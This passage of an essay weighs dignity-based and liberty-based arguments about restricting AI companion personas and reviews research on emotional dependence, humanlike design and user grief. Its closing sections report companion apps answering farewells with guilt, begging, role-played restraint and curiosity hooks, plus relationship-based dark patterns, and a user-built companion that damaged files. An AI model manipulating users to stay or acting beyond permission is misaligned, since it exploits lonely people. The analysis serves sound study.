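Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the classic case against interfering with conduct that mainly concerns the person herself. Denise cares more about how her life goes than any official does, and she knows things an official can't, such as what a night of emergency calls is like and how she felt in her marriage. Mill thought that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place, because it tends to act on its own distaste. He also wanted people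 to try different ways of living so that they and others could learn from the results. Denise's two years of mornings with Martin are a good example of this.

None of this requires anyone to approve. Mill thought that people could reason with someone whose choices they disliked, plead with her or avoid her company. Denise's sister can tell her that Martin isn't worth the subscription and refuse to discuss the pig farm.

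Mill was less certain about businesses that profit from other people's choices. He thought the law had to tolerate gambling but could not decide whether it should tolerate the keeper of a gambling house, who has an interest in encouraging it. A company that sells AI companions has a similar interest in encouraging their use, so someone who agrees with Mill can support fairly strict rules about how it sells them. But Mill objected to sales bans and other laws meant to keep a product from people because they restricted the buyer's liberty, regardless of their effect on the seller's.

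Mill's argument relies partly on the assumption that people usually judge their own interests best. If good studies showed that companions left most users worse off, this part of the argument would be weaker. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg tried to avoid relying on that assumption. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he compared a person's authority over her own life to a country's sovereignty. A neighbouring country might run the railways better, but that doesn't entitle it to seize them. Likewise, Denise doesn't lose the right to decide about Martin by deciding badly. Like other soft paternalists, Feinberg made an exception for choices that are not voluntary enough.

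A defender of a ban can turn to legal moralism instead and say that he only wants to forbid something degrading. Feinberg argued against this kind of reply in *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988). He accepted that some things, which he called "free-floating" evils, may be bad even though they wrong nobody. But he denied that they justify criminal punishment, because no victim has a grievance. A stranger may be disgusted to learn that Denise talks to Martin, but she has not done anything to him.

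The American writer Irving Kristol raised the hardest example for Feinberg when he asked whether liberals would let consenting adults fight as gladiators in Yankee Stadium. Feinberg's answer relied heavily on the danger that such shows would brutalise the spectators, who might then harm other people. Pinker similarly allows that dwarf tossing might encourage people to mistreat everyone with dwarfism, but he says a restrictive law needs evidence that it does.

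Many readers would ban gladiator fights even if every spectator went home as gentle as before, so they must think that some free-floating evils are bad enough to forbid. Feinberg was also writing about criminal law, and fining a company is milder than imprisoning people, so his argument doesn't exclude every restriction on personas. But anyone who relies on the gladiator example has to explain why a persona's Norfolk accent and endearments belong in the same category as two men killing each other for a crowd.

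### Wackenheim's retort

Wackenheim, the performer in the dwarf-tossing case, told the Human Rights Committee that the ban was itself an affront to his dignity. France replied that the bans recognised and enforced his right to have his dignity respected. By then the company had stopped the shows and he was out of work. His lawyer asked whether mayors were now to defend human dignity and courts to rule on citizens' happiness.

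Denise could make the same retort, and it is hard to see who could speak for her dignity while she disagreed. Former users who regret their own companions can describe what happened to them, which may be useful evidence, but they can't complain on her behalf. Pinker thought dignity appealed to would-be regulators because it lets third parties judge what people have knowingly chosen.

A philosopher may still be right that Denise, like Hill's Deferential Wife, misjudges her own standing. But being right about this doesn't give the philosopher authority over her. A surgeon may know that a patient needs an operation and still have to get her consent.

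Feinberg made a related point in 1970 with an imaginary place called Nowheresville, which Darwall discusses in a review of Michael Rosen's book on dignity (*Dignity*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). Its people recognise moral duties, including a duty not to torture, but nobody there can claim decent treatment as a right. Feinberg suggested that human dignity may simply be the recognisable capacity to assert such claims. Darwall adds that someone with a right can also consent to things, demand compensation and forgive. If a government defends Denise's dignity over her objections, it treats her a little like a resident of Nowheresville, because officials may be very careful with her but give her no say over how they protect her.

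But Wackenheim's idea of dignity was no clearer than France's. If dignity consists in having a job, as he claimed, then every factory closure violates it. *Does Dignity Help in Thinking about Paternalism?* argues that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's conception of dignity is too undeveloped to explain when and why it is wrong, all things considered, for one adult to interfere with another for her own good. Denise might do better to leave dignity out of her case and argue, following Mill, that how she spends her mornings is her own business.

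### Giving dignity a definite content

Several philosophers think that critics such as Macklin gave up on dignity too early. Waldron (2009), in *Dignity and Rank*, treats dignity as a principle of both morality and law, and thinks law is the better place to look for its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity* explains that the word once meant the high rank that only nobles had. On Waldron's account, modern societies have kept that rank and extended it to everyone. We can therefore find out what dignity requires by looking at the definite rights that express this status.

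Waldron's view seems to favour Denise, since a duke could keep eccentric company without a magistrate inspecting it. But rank also restricted the people who held it. Before the French Revolution, a nobleman who kept a shop could lose his privileges, because trade was beneath him. Someone might argue that affectionate chats with software are likewise beneath a human being, but the nobleman's penalty was to lose his rank, and human dignity is supposed to be a rank that nobody can lose. If Denise still has it after two years with Martin, she still has the rights that come with it, including the right to run her private life.

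Coghlan objects that Waldron's account of dignity as social rank leaves out much of what people mean by dignity, especially the basic worth of every human being. Waldron's account may be narrow in this way, but it can still be clear.

Rosen distinguishes several senses of dignity, including elevated status, human worth, dignified behaviour and being treated with dignity, which includes not being humiliated. He used these distinctions to criticise the Wackenheim ruling. According to the Washington Examiner's *Dignity Defined*, he considers dwarf tossing undignified behaviour rather than a violation of human dignity. UK Human Rights Blog's *Defining "dignity"* (2012) reports his view that Wackenheim's humiliation was voluntary and as much an exercise of autonomy as any other choice.

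Rosen does accept some duties that benefit nobody. He thinks people should treat corpses with respect, even if no living person would be affected, because this expresses respect for humanity. This is probably the best support in his work for a persona ban. A defender of the ban could argue that people should likewise reserve the language of love for those who can love, to honour what love is. But such a duty is far from enough to justify a law that enforces it against someone's wishes. States punish grave robbers, who act without the dead person's permission, but many also let people donate their bodies to medical schools.

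Suzy Killmister's *Contours of Dignity* (2020) gives the idea more detailed content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes its three strands:

- Personal dignity depends on standards that a person applies to herself, which she finds it ennobling to uphold or disgraceful to break.
- Social dignity depends on standards of the same kind that her community applies to her.
- Status dignity comes from belonging to a category, such as human beings, whose members the community must treat with respect.

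Killmister's strands of dignity give different results for Denise. Suppose she has always thought it shameful to borrow money for luxuries, and Martin pleads until she takes out a loan for a premium plan. The company has then damaged her personal dignity by her own standards. Martin telling her that he loves her doesn't break any of them. It may break her neighbours' standards, in which case she loses some social dignity if they find out. That doesn't make a ban a good remedy. Many communities used to think it disgraceful to be an unmarried mother, and the right remedy was for those communities to change their standards. Officials may themselves fail to respect Denise's status dignity if they don't let her, a competent adult, choose her own conversations.

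These accounts answer the charge of emptiness well. One can disagree with Killmister, but it would be odd to call her view vacuous. The accounts don't answer Mill's or Feinberg's objections to paternalism, though, and the more precisely an account defines dignity, the more often dignity supports the willing adult. Critics of companions can still turn to van der Rijt and colleagues' argument from self-respect, which is quite precise and counts against the willing adult. But it concerns what Denise owes herself, so it is especially open to the charge of paternalism.

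### Liberty is vague too

Defenders of dignity also point out that the terms their critics prefer are not much clearer. A review of the debate that Macklin started, *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020), observes that people also use "autonomy" and "respect for persons" vaguely and as slogans. Liberty is similarly unclear. In 1905 the US Supreme Court used the constitutional protection of liberty to strike down a limit on bakers' working hours, and in 2003 it used the same protection to strike down a ban on gay sex. Americans still argue about what liberty means, but few think judges should therefore ignore it.

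Courts make broad words usable by drawing narrower rules from the cases they decide, as German judges did with the object formula. Barnes argues in *Constitutional Dignity* that dignity can be determinate and coherent enough for Australian constitutional law without one formula for every context. However, McCrudden (2008) finds in *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights* that dignity's meaning varies between countries and over time, and that the concept tends to give judges more discretion, though he still thinks it has an important role. Rao (2011) argues in *Three Concepts of Dignity* that constitutional courts use several conceptions of dignity that often conflict in contentious cases, so judges have to choose between them.

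The comparison with liberty is a good reply to the complaint that dignity is vague, but it doesn't answer the charges of redundancy or paternalism. A clear word can still duplicate another one. Vagueness also tends to matter more when officials rely on a word to take something away. If judges are unsure how far liberty extends and read it broadly, people can usually carry on as before, whereas an equally broad reading of dignity as a ground for bans may take Martin away from Denise. The bakers are an exception, because a broad reading of liberty denied them a shorter working day.

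### What a dignity claim has to specify

Someone who wants to restrict personas for the sake of dignity can avoid both criticisms, but only by being much more specific than most people who use the word. The claim has to state:

1. whose dignity is at stake, whether the user's, another person's or humanity's;
2. what dignity means in this context, such as rank, self-respect or freedom from humiliation;
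3. which conduct offends against it, in enough detail that some personas would pass;
4. what remains of the complaint without deception, manipulation, harm and inequality;
5. who has a grievance against the company or, if nobody does, why the state may act anyway.

The rule "No company may offer a persona that offends human dignity" specifies almost nothing about whom it protects, what it protects them from, or which personas it allows. A rule against having a persona humiliate subscribers who can't pay is much more specific. It protects a subscriber from humiliation, which wrongs her even when nobody has lied to her, and it leaves kinder personas alone. She also has an obvious grievance, so helping her doesn't require overruling her.

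A ban on professed love is harder to judge than it may seem. Its drafters could say that it protects the user's self-respect, and that a declaration of love invites her to answer software as though it were a person. That claim would be specific enough that Macklin's criticism would no longer apply. But they would also have to say who has a grievance, and Denise doesn't. They could instead appeal to humanity and argue, against Feinberg, that a state may forbid an evil that wrongs nobody in particular. They should then explain why the same reasoning wouldn't also forbid a human operator on a paid chat line to tell lonely callers that she loves them.

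## What does the evidence show about emotional dependence on chatbots?

The case for restricting AI companions because they harm people doesn't need a theory of dignity, but it does need evidence of harm. Critics most often cite emotional dependence, which means relying on a chatbot for emotional needs in a way that the user finds hard to reduce or that displaces other parts of life. Talking to Martin most mornings for two years doesn't by itself make Denise dependent. She would be dependent if she gave up her Sundays with her sister to talk to him, or if she tried to cut down and couldn't.

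No study measures emotional dependence itself. Some researchers ask people whether they feel they need the chatbot and how distressed they are without it. Others ask how sad people feel when a conversation ends, or look for signs of grief in Reddit posts. These measures can give different results, since someone who is sad to say goodnight to a chatbot may still have plenty of friends.

News stories about chatbots and loneliness tend to merge three questions: whether using a chatbot makes people dependent or lonelier, whether people who are already lonely use chatbots more, and whether a plainer chatbot would have the same effect as a humanlike one. A law against humanlike features can reduce dependence only if those features contribute to it.

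### Four trials

Surveys comparing users with non-users can't settle the first question, because the groups differ in too many other ways. Randomised trials provide better evidence because researchers assign participants to chatbots at random.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, which MIT ran with OpenAI. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* reports a 21-day trial of Replika. Psychologists at the University of British Columbia ran the newest trial, which UBC News summarises in *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*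 (2026).

| Trial | People | Length | Chatbot and daily use | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | 28 days | ChatGPT, at least 5 minutes | Text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice; personal, impersonal or free topics |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British adults | 4 weeks | A Llama model, 5 to 10 minutes every weekday | Five levels of warmth; emotional or political topics; memory or no memory |
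| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 183 adults | 21 days | Replika, at least 10 minutes | Replika or word games |
| UBC News | 296 first-semester students | 2 weeks | A supportive AI "friend" | The AI, a fellow student or a one-sentence journal |

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, neither the kind of voice nor the topic had a significant effect on loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use (roughly, compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life). People who chose to spend longer with the chatbot had worse outcomes, whichever version they used. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the versions but let participants choose how long to chat, so the trial cannot show that longer chats caused the worse outcomes. For example, a man whose marriage is failing may talk to ChatGPT for longer that month and also end the month lonelier.

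Participants in the trial didn't use the chatbot much. According to a March 2025 draft of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, they averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. After the first week, the average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the fall could have been due to ChatGPT or the time of year. The draft also described some differences between voice and text, but the later abstract reports none.

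Some of the researchers work for OpenAI, which is a reason for caution about a result that suits the company. But they committed to their main questions in advance, according to the companion paper *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), and they published the unflattering finding about heavy users.

Kirk and colleagues controlled the chatbot's manner more finely. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with seeking a relationship, and added or subtracted it in different amounts. This gave them five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm ones joked, simulated emotions, claimed experiences of their own and expressed interest in the user.

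People became more attached to the warm versions. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated their sadness at the end of conversations about 6 points higher than people with cold versions did. By the end of the month, they also rated their wish for future AI companionship about 6 points higher. People found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones, but the difference fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth.

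The researchers also gave participants a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end, which took a little extra time, and 44% did. This test had the advantage of not relying on people to describe their own feelings. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, a month earlier. But people with warm versions were no more likely overall to say goodbye than people with cold ones, so some of the goodbyes may have been ordinary politeness towards something they had talked to for a month.

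This attachment had no measurable effect on health, which Kirk and colleagues assessed with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, wellbeing and social ties. Warmth made no measurable difference to emotional health, and the estimate was precise enough to make an effect larger than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction unlikely.

People who discussed their feelings with a chatbot for a month ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed British politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they did no worse than people who had chatted only once, while the politics group did better than both. The difference therefore seems to reflect a mild benefit from discussing politics rather than harm from discussing feelings. The comparison with the single-chat group is less reliable, though, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to it.

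The Replika trial directly tested whether companions are habit-forming. Four weeks after it ended, the researchers asked participants whether they had carried on with their daily task. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the word games (Wordle, Connections and the *New York Times* mini crossword) were more habit-forming than Replika. These games are strong competition, but a product that formed a habit in most people who tried it would surely have done better than they did.

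These trials are fairly reassuring about ordinary people who use a chatbot for a few minutes a day because a researcher asked them to. They provide much less evidence about people who seek out a companion, customise it and use it for years. Whether people choose to use a chatbot this way may itself matter. A second paper from the MIT and OpenAI trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), concludes that emotional support from AI is better only for people who chose it, but that it shifts preferences even among people who didn't.

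### Short relief and lasting loneliness

AI companions seem to make people feel less lonely for a while. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, De Freitas and colleagues found that they can reduce loneliness "on par with human interactions".

The British Columbia trial suggests the opposite. After two weeks, only the students who texted another student were less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students who talked to the chatbot did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal, even though the researchers had designed the chatbot to be an ideal supportive friend.

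The two findings are compatible if talking to a chatbot relieves loneliness for an evening without changing it over weeks. Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern in mood. People felt better straight after talking to a warm version than after talking to a cold one, but the gain shrank over the month and did not lead to better mental health. Brief comfort can still be worthwhile even if it doesn't make people less lonely in the long run.

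The students were also a special case because they had just started university, were surrounded by strangers who wanted friends, and might live down the corridor from the person texting them. Denise finishes work at dawn, when the people she might text are mostly asleep. For someone in her position, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be nobody. The trial suggests that a chatbot does about as well as a diary, which is disappointing for a subscription product but isn't harm.

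### Do lonely people use chatbots more?

If loneliness leads people to chatbots, users will be lonelier than other people even if chatbots have no effect on them. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn tried to find out whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. They surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year.

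The results depend on how loneliness was measured. With a broad measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more for social purposes, but more chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. With a single question about emotional isolation, more use did predict more loneliness later. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn said that the link from feeling less connected to later chatbot use is intuitive, and that the link from chatbot use to later loneliness is more surprising and important.

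The second result is also weaker, because it rests on one question. Folk and Dunn call their broader measure more stable, describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. It seems fairly safe to say that lonely people turn to chatbots. It is less certain, but reasonable to suspect, that chatbots then make them lonelier.

Denise has more in common with the participants in Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Living with AI Companions*, who all already used Character.AI when the study began. The researchers surveyed 1,182 American users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the service intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship at the follow-up, and to confide in it more. Those who were still deeply engaged by then reported lower wellbeing. They also spent less time with other people in person, which was itself associated with lower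 wellbeing and accounted for most of the link.

These links are weak. People who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensively spent, on average, 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people, and the resulting difference in wellbeing was about 0.02. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, so companions may have replaced friends, or people whose friends had moved away may have spent more time with companions. How much someone used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later.

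The researchers lost 63% of their participants, mostly because people had left the website where they were recruited. Intensive users were less likely to return. If they were the people with the worst problems, the study understates the harm, and the researchers' statistical corrections can only partly fix this. However, 108 of the 439 who returned, about a quarter, had given up Character.AI altogether within a year, which is hard to reconcile with widespread dependence.

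Averages may also hide opposite effects on different people. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes related research in which users with few social ties who sought emotional support from companions had lower wellbeing. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, proposes that the same system intensifies each user's existing emotional state, so some people do better and others do worse. Thirty interviews can't establish that, but it would explain why large studies keep finding average effects close to zero while some users describe their companions as a lifeline and others as a disaster.

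If the danger is losing contact with people, we learn more about Denise from her Sundays with her sister than from the number of mornings she spends with Martin. But neither a regulator nor the company can see those Sundays.

### Does humanlike design make the difference?

Kirk and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that design matters, because they changed only the chatbot's warmth. Warmth increased attachment up to a point, with a moderately warm version producing the most. People liked the warmest version less, perhaps because it overdid the emotion. The researchers then scored the warmth of 100 existing models and found that models had become warmer each year from 2023 to 2025. In warmth, the typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from the unaltered Llama model to the version that produced the most attachment.

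This supports some concern about humanlike personas in general, but it provides little evidence about the effect of any particular feature, because the warm versions differed from the cold ones in humour, personality, simulated emotion, claimed experiences and interest in the user all at once. A ban on professed feelings would remove only one of these. Martin could still ask about Denise's shift and joke about pigs, and nobody has tested whether she would then be less attached to him.

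Kirk and colleagues did test memory separately. Participants easily noticed whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but its memory had little effect on most outcomes. Memory therefore does not appear to be what binds users to a companion, at least in the first month.

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, tested humanlike design in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Each of their 2,400 participants chatted with GPT-4o, knowing it was an AI. The researchers varied the chatbot's presentation and sociability. The humanlike presentation included a name such as Alex, a human emoji, informal language and replies that arrived at varying speeds. Sociability meant warmth, empathy and friendly follow-up questions.

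People who got both rated the chatbot about 0.4 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than people who got neither. They also wrote more to it, though the effect was small (a quarter of a standard deviation). But they didn't trust it more. In a game with real incentives, participants chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. The two groups entrusted almost the same amount, and the researchers could rule out even a small difference.

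Results varied by country. In Brazil, humanlike design made people more eager to use the AI again, more inclined to see it as a friend and, by their own account, more trusting of it. In Japan, the version with humanlike presentation but no added warmth reduced all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may notice inauthenticity more readily. With about 100 people per version in each country, the evidence for these differences is only tentative. The researchers' claim that their design reliably increased anthropomorphism in all the countries seems too strong, because when they asked participants directly how humanlike the chatbot was, the full humanlike version had a significant effect only in Brazil, Germany and the United States.

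The experiment weakens a common argument for restricting personas, that a name and a friendly manner trick people into relying on a machine. It provides little evidence about dependence, because its conditions were very different from using a persona that says "I love you" every morning. People had one conversation on a harmless everyday subject, and the researchers set limits to stop the chatbot from deceiving anyone.

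In an earlier part of the same project, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked 1,100 people in ten countries what had made a chatbot seem human or not. About a third mentioned how the conversation flowed, and nearly a quarter mentioned how quickly it replied. Fewer than 1 in 200 mentioned consciousness or a soul. Banning talk of feelings would therefore not change most of what people notice, and a regulator could hardly ban conversations that flow well. Asked what they would prefer in future, 76% wanted an AI more humanlike than the one they had just used.

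Users may also supply much of the relationship themselves. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 people who already had AI companions, then asked 110 of them to talk once a week to a generic "Study Bot" with no particular persona. At first they saw the bot quite differently from their own companions, but by the third week their views of the two had begun to converge.

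Everyone in that study was already used to companion chatbots, so we don't know whether a newcomer would warm to the Study Bot in the same way. But the study suggests that a user like Denise, moved to a plainer chatbot, might soon talk to it much as she talks to Martin. In the Replika trial, people who wanted company and support on the first day later saw Replika as more humanlike, although those who were merely lonelier did not. The people who saw it as more humanlike mostly reported that it had been good for their relationships with family and friends.

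The MIT and OpenAI trial found no significant difference between an expressive voice and a neutral one. Together with the British results, this suggests that humanlike design somewhat increases attachment and that some features matter much more than others, but nobody yet knows which ones. No trial has shown that humanlike design causes dependence that damages someone's life.

### When a companion changes or disappears

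Some evidence comes from how users react when a company changes their companions. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play without warning. Users could still talk to their companions, which kept their names and faces. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that users could still feel their companion was no longer the same individual, mourn it and suffer worse mental health.

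Other users lost their companions completely. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, with about a week's notice, a researcher collected accounts from 58 users. Most experienced a real loss, many described it as a death, and many tried to rebuild the companion on another service. OpenAI's temporary removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 provoked similar grief. Research on #Keep4o, the protest movement that followed, found that people objected partly because they relied on the model for practical purposes, partly because they were attached to it, and partly because the company had given them no choice. OpenAI retired the model in 2026.

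Grief of this kind has become common enough for researchers to study it across many users. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to very attached users, cites an analysis of the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI that documents emotional dependency and grief when one version of a model replaces another. Do and colleagues compiled 30 cases from 2023 to 2026 in which a company withdrew or changed a companion. For 19 of them, they used software to classify some seven million Reddit posts and comments from the 90 days before the change and the two weeks after it. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa as comparisons to account for other events at the time.

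After a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11%, though the range of plausible values for suicidal thoughts includes no change. The odds that a post expressed suicidal thoughts rose by a further 46% when the company removed something users relied on for the relationship, compared with changes that left the relationship intact. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export old conversations. Stress began to fade within the two weeks.

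These figures describe forums, so they don't show how any individual fared. Distressed users may post more after a change while contented ones stay quiet. Do and colleagues also included most cases only if users were recorded reacting badly, so their collection is bound to make changes look more upsetting than a random sample would. Still, the rise came soon after each change and was larger when users lost more, as one would expect if the changes caused it.

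Supporters of restrictions could cite this distress as proof of dependence, since people suffer without what they depend on, while opponents could cite it as proof that restrictions hurt people. Both have a point, but grief alone doesn't distinguish dependence from love. A widower can grieve for months without having been dependent on his wife, and most of us expect grief when a good marriage ends.

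The evidence is more useful as a warning about how a restriction could hurt users. About half of the 30 changes were made for safety, regulation or other outside rules. The Replika case is also the nearest precedent for a ban on chatbots professing feelings, because the companion stayed while the company removed one kind of intimacy. If the government stopped Martin from saying that he loves Denise, it would repeat that change by law, though it could do so more gently by giving users notice. In an experiment that Do and colleagues describe, people felt less loss when they knew in advance that an AI interaction was going to end, especially if they were strongly attached.

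### How many people are seriously affected?

Nobody has a good estimate of how many users are seriously dependent on chatbots. The figure most likely to circulate is 23%, the share of participants whom Kirk and colleagues put in a "dependency" group because they wanted the chatbot more over the month while liking it less. This is not a rate of addiction. The researchers sorted people into four groups by whether their wanting and liking scores were rising or falling, and random changes would have put about a quarter of people in each group. Small changes could also place someone in the dependency group, such as feeling slightly sadder at each goodbye and slightly more bored during the conversations.

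The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more ended up in the dependency group. When they also discussed their feelings, it was about one more for every 11. So warmth and intimate conversation push some people towards this pattern, which matters for whether users want what is good for them. But participants could be counted in the dependency group without showing that they had lost sleep, money or friends.

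If serious dependence normally involves daily use, it affected at most about 4% of British adults, the share who were using AI for emotional purposes every day when the trial began. That is about one in eight of those who had used it for emotional purposes in the past year. The true share is probably much lower, since most people who do something every day could stop. The evidence is consistent with anything from a fraction of one per cent of users to a few per cent. The share could be considerably higher among devoted users of companion apps, but general surveys and short trials are most likely to miss them. Because so many people now use chatbots, even a fraction of one per cent would be a large number of people in trouble.

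If better research showed that 5% of users were seriously dependent, governments would have a strong reason to act, as they do with gambling, because these people would be losing things they themselves value. But this would not show that anyone had violated their dignity. People also depend emotionally on spouses, priests and pets. A man who can't face the day without phoning his mother may need help, but he hasn't lost any of his worth, and his mother hasn't degraded him by answering.

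To argue that emotional dependence violates dignity, a critic also has to show how the dependence came about. If a company identified its loneliest users and trained Martin to make them feel unable to leave, it would be treating users like Denise as a source of revenue, which both conceptions of dignity condemn. The evidence would have to come from what the company did and what Martin said when Denise tried to leave, because a questionnaire about her loneliness can't show either.

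## When does wanting a companion count as a free choice?

To justify restricting Martin, a soft paternalist would only need to show that Denise's wish to talk to him isn't really voluntary, not that he makes her lonelier or degrades her.

Her wish is voluntary, roughly speaking, if it meets four conditions:

1. She knows that Martin is an AI.
2. Neither the company nor the persona is manipulating her.
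3. She could leave if she decided to.
4. She would endorse the wish if she thought it over and knew the relevant facts.

Hardly any choice would pass the strictest version of this test. People get engaged on holiday and buy houses after one viewing, and the state doesn't stop them. Feinberg thought the standard should depend on the stakes, so a dangerous or irreversible choice must be more voluntary than a trivial one before others have to leave the person alone. Denise can delete Martin tomorrow, so her morning chats only need to meet a modest standard. If she wanted to remortgage her flat to pay for him, others could reasonably ask more questions.

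### What does the user have to know?

Denise easily meets the first condition, but a user can know that a companion is an AI and still misunderstand what it tells her. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had begun romances with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. One woman, feeling lonely on a trip, sent her companion a photo of where she was. It recommended a nearby restaurant and claimed to have eaten there with colleagues. She knew it had made this up and felt less lonely anyway. Another woman, who also knew her companion was software, asked whether he would look for her if he came into the real world. When he promised to, she concluded that he "probably really did love me".

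A warm persona can also change what its users believe about AI. Kirk and colleagues assigned people either warm or cold chatbots. After a month, those with warm chatbots believed more strongly that AI is conscious and has feelings than those with cold ones did, by about 5 points out of 100. A single conversation had no such effect. Most participants still thought that AI wasn't conscious, and since nobody knows for certain, a small shift doesn't make someone misinformed. But it does suggest that a notice on the first day may not permanently settle what users believe.

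Users need to know more if a companion can act outside the chat. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) examines companions that people build or modify themselves. One participant restricted a companion's access to files only after it had damaged some. Another relied on an informal agreement that the companion would ask first, which worked only as long as the companion complied. The study concludes that disclosure laws such as California's SB 243 miss the central question of who decides what the AI may do and whether anyone can enforce those decisions. Martin only talks, so his users mainly need to know that he is an AI.

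### What happens when users say goodbye

Persuasion gives someone a reason to do something, whereas manipulation gives them a false reason or bypasses their judgement. Companion apps have an unusual opportunity to manipulate users, because many say when they are about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found a farewell in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a wellbeing app. The longer people had been chatting, the more likely they were to say goodbye.

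They then checked how six popular apps respond to a goodbye, using 200 conversations on each. The language model GPT-4o wrote the user's side of every chat, and the goodbye came from a prepared list, although they call these "real farewells" in their abstract. After only four exchanges, the five commercial apps answered the goodbye with some form of emotional manipulation 37.4% of the time on average. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, the sixth app, never did it, so an app can evidently respond to a goodbye without manipulation.

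The 37.4% figure includes some fairly mild replies. The most common type was a complaint that the user was leaving too soon, which a friend might make at the end of a party. The researchers also counted two harsher types: replies that suggested the companion would suffer if the user left, and role-played attempts to physically restrain the user. Based on the published percentages, these two made up at most 13% of all the replies from the commercial apps.

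De Freitas and colleagues tested such replies by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes, say goodbye, and then leave whenever they liked. When the chatbot replied with a polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Begging and role-played restraint also kept people longer, though less effectively. The "one more thing" reply made people curious, while other tactics made them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. Among those who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it.

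Staying for another minute and a half doesn't mean the participants were trapped, and they said goodbye because the researchers told them to, not because they needed to leave. The hook is also much like a cliffhanger at the end of a television episode, which few people would say makes watching the next episode involuntary. Begging is more clearly manipulative because it gives the user a false reason to stay by suggesting that someone will suffer if she leaves. Even then, the manipulation mainly affects the extra minutes she stays, and doesn't show that she was manipulated into opening the app.

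Users may themselves punish crude tactics by leaving the app. In a further experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 70 out of 100 after begging, 46 after a neutral goodbye and 43 after the "one more thing" hook. Competition might therefore discourage begging but would do little about hooks. Awareness may help more. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, the summary of a later talk, De Freitas (2026) reports that people who notice the manipulative intent are less drawn in by curiosity.

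In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) looked for pressure beyond farewells in five of the most widely used companion apps, as they stood in November 2025: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. A researcher followed a script on each app, from signing up to paying and cancelling, and others marked every "dark pattern" in the recordings. They defined a dark pattern as any interface that steers or misinforms users for the designer's benefit and at the user's expense, whether or not anyone intended it. They found 276 across the five apps.

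Many of these are familiar from other apps, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny cross, and they don't make anyone's affection for a persona less voluntary. Others use the relationship. Replika displays the user's companion behind the subscription screen, and three of the apps award relationship levels that can unlock greater "intimacy". When the researchers wrote that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character begged them not to go and said it would miss them "deeply". HiWaifu's character made a slightly guilt-inducing remark and walked away. These were single replies to new accounts, so they show what a user may encounter but not how often.

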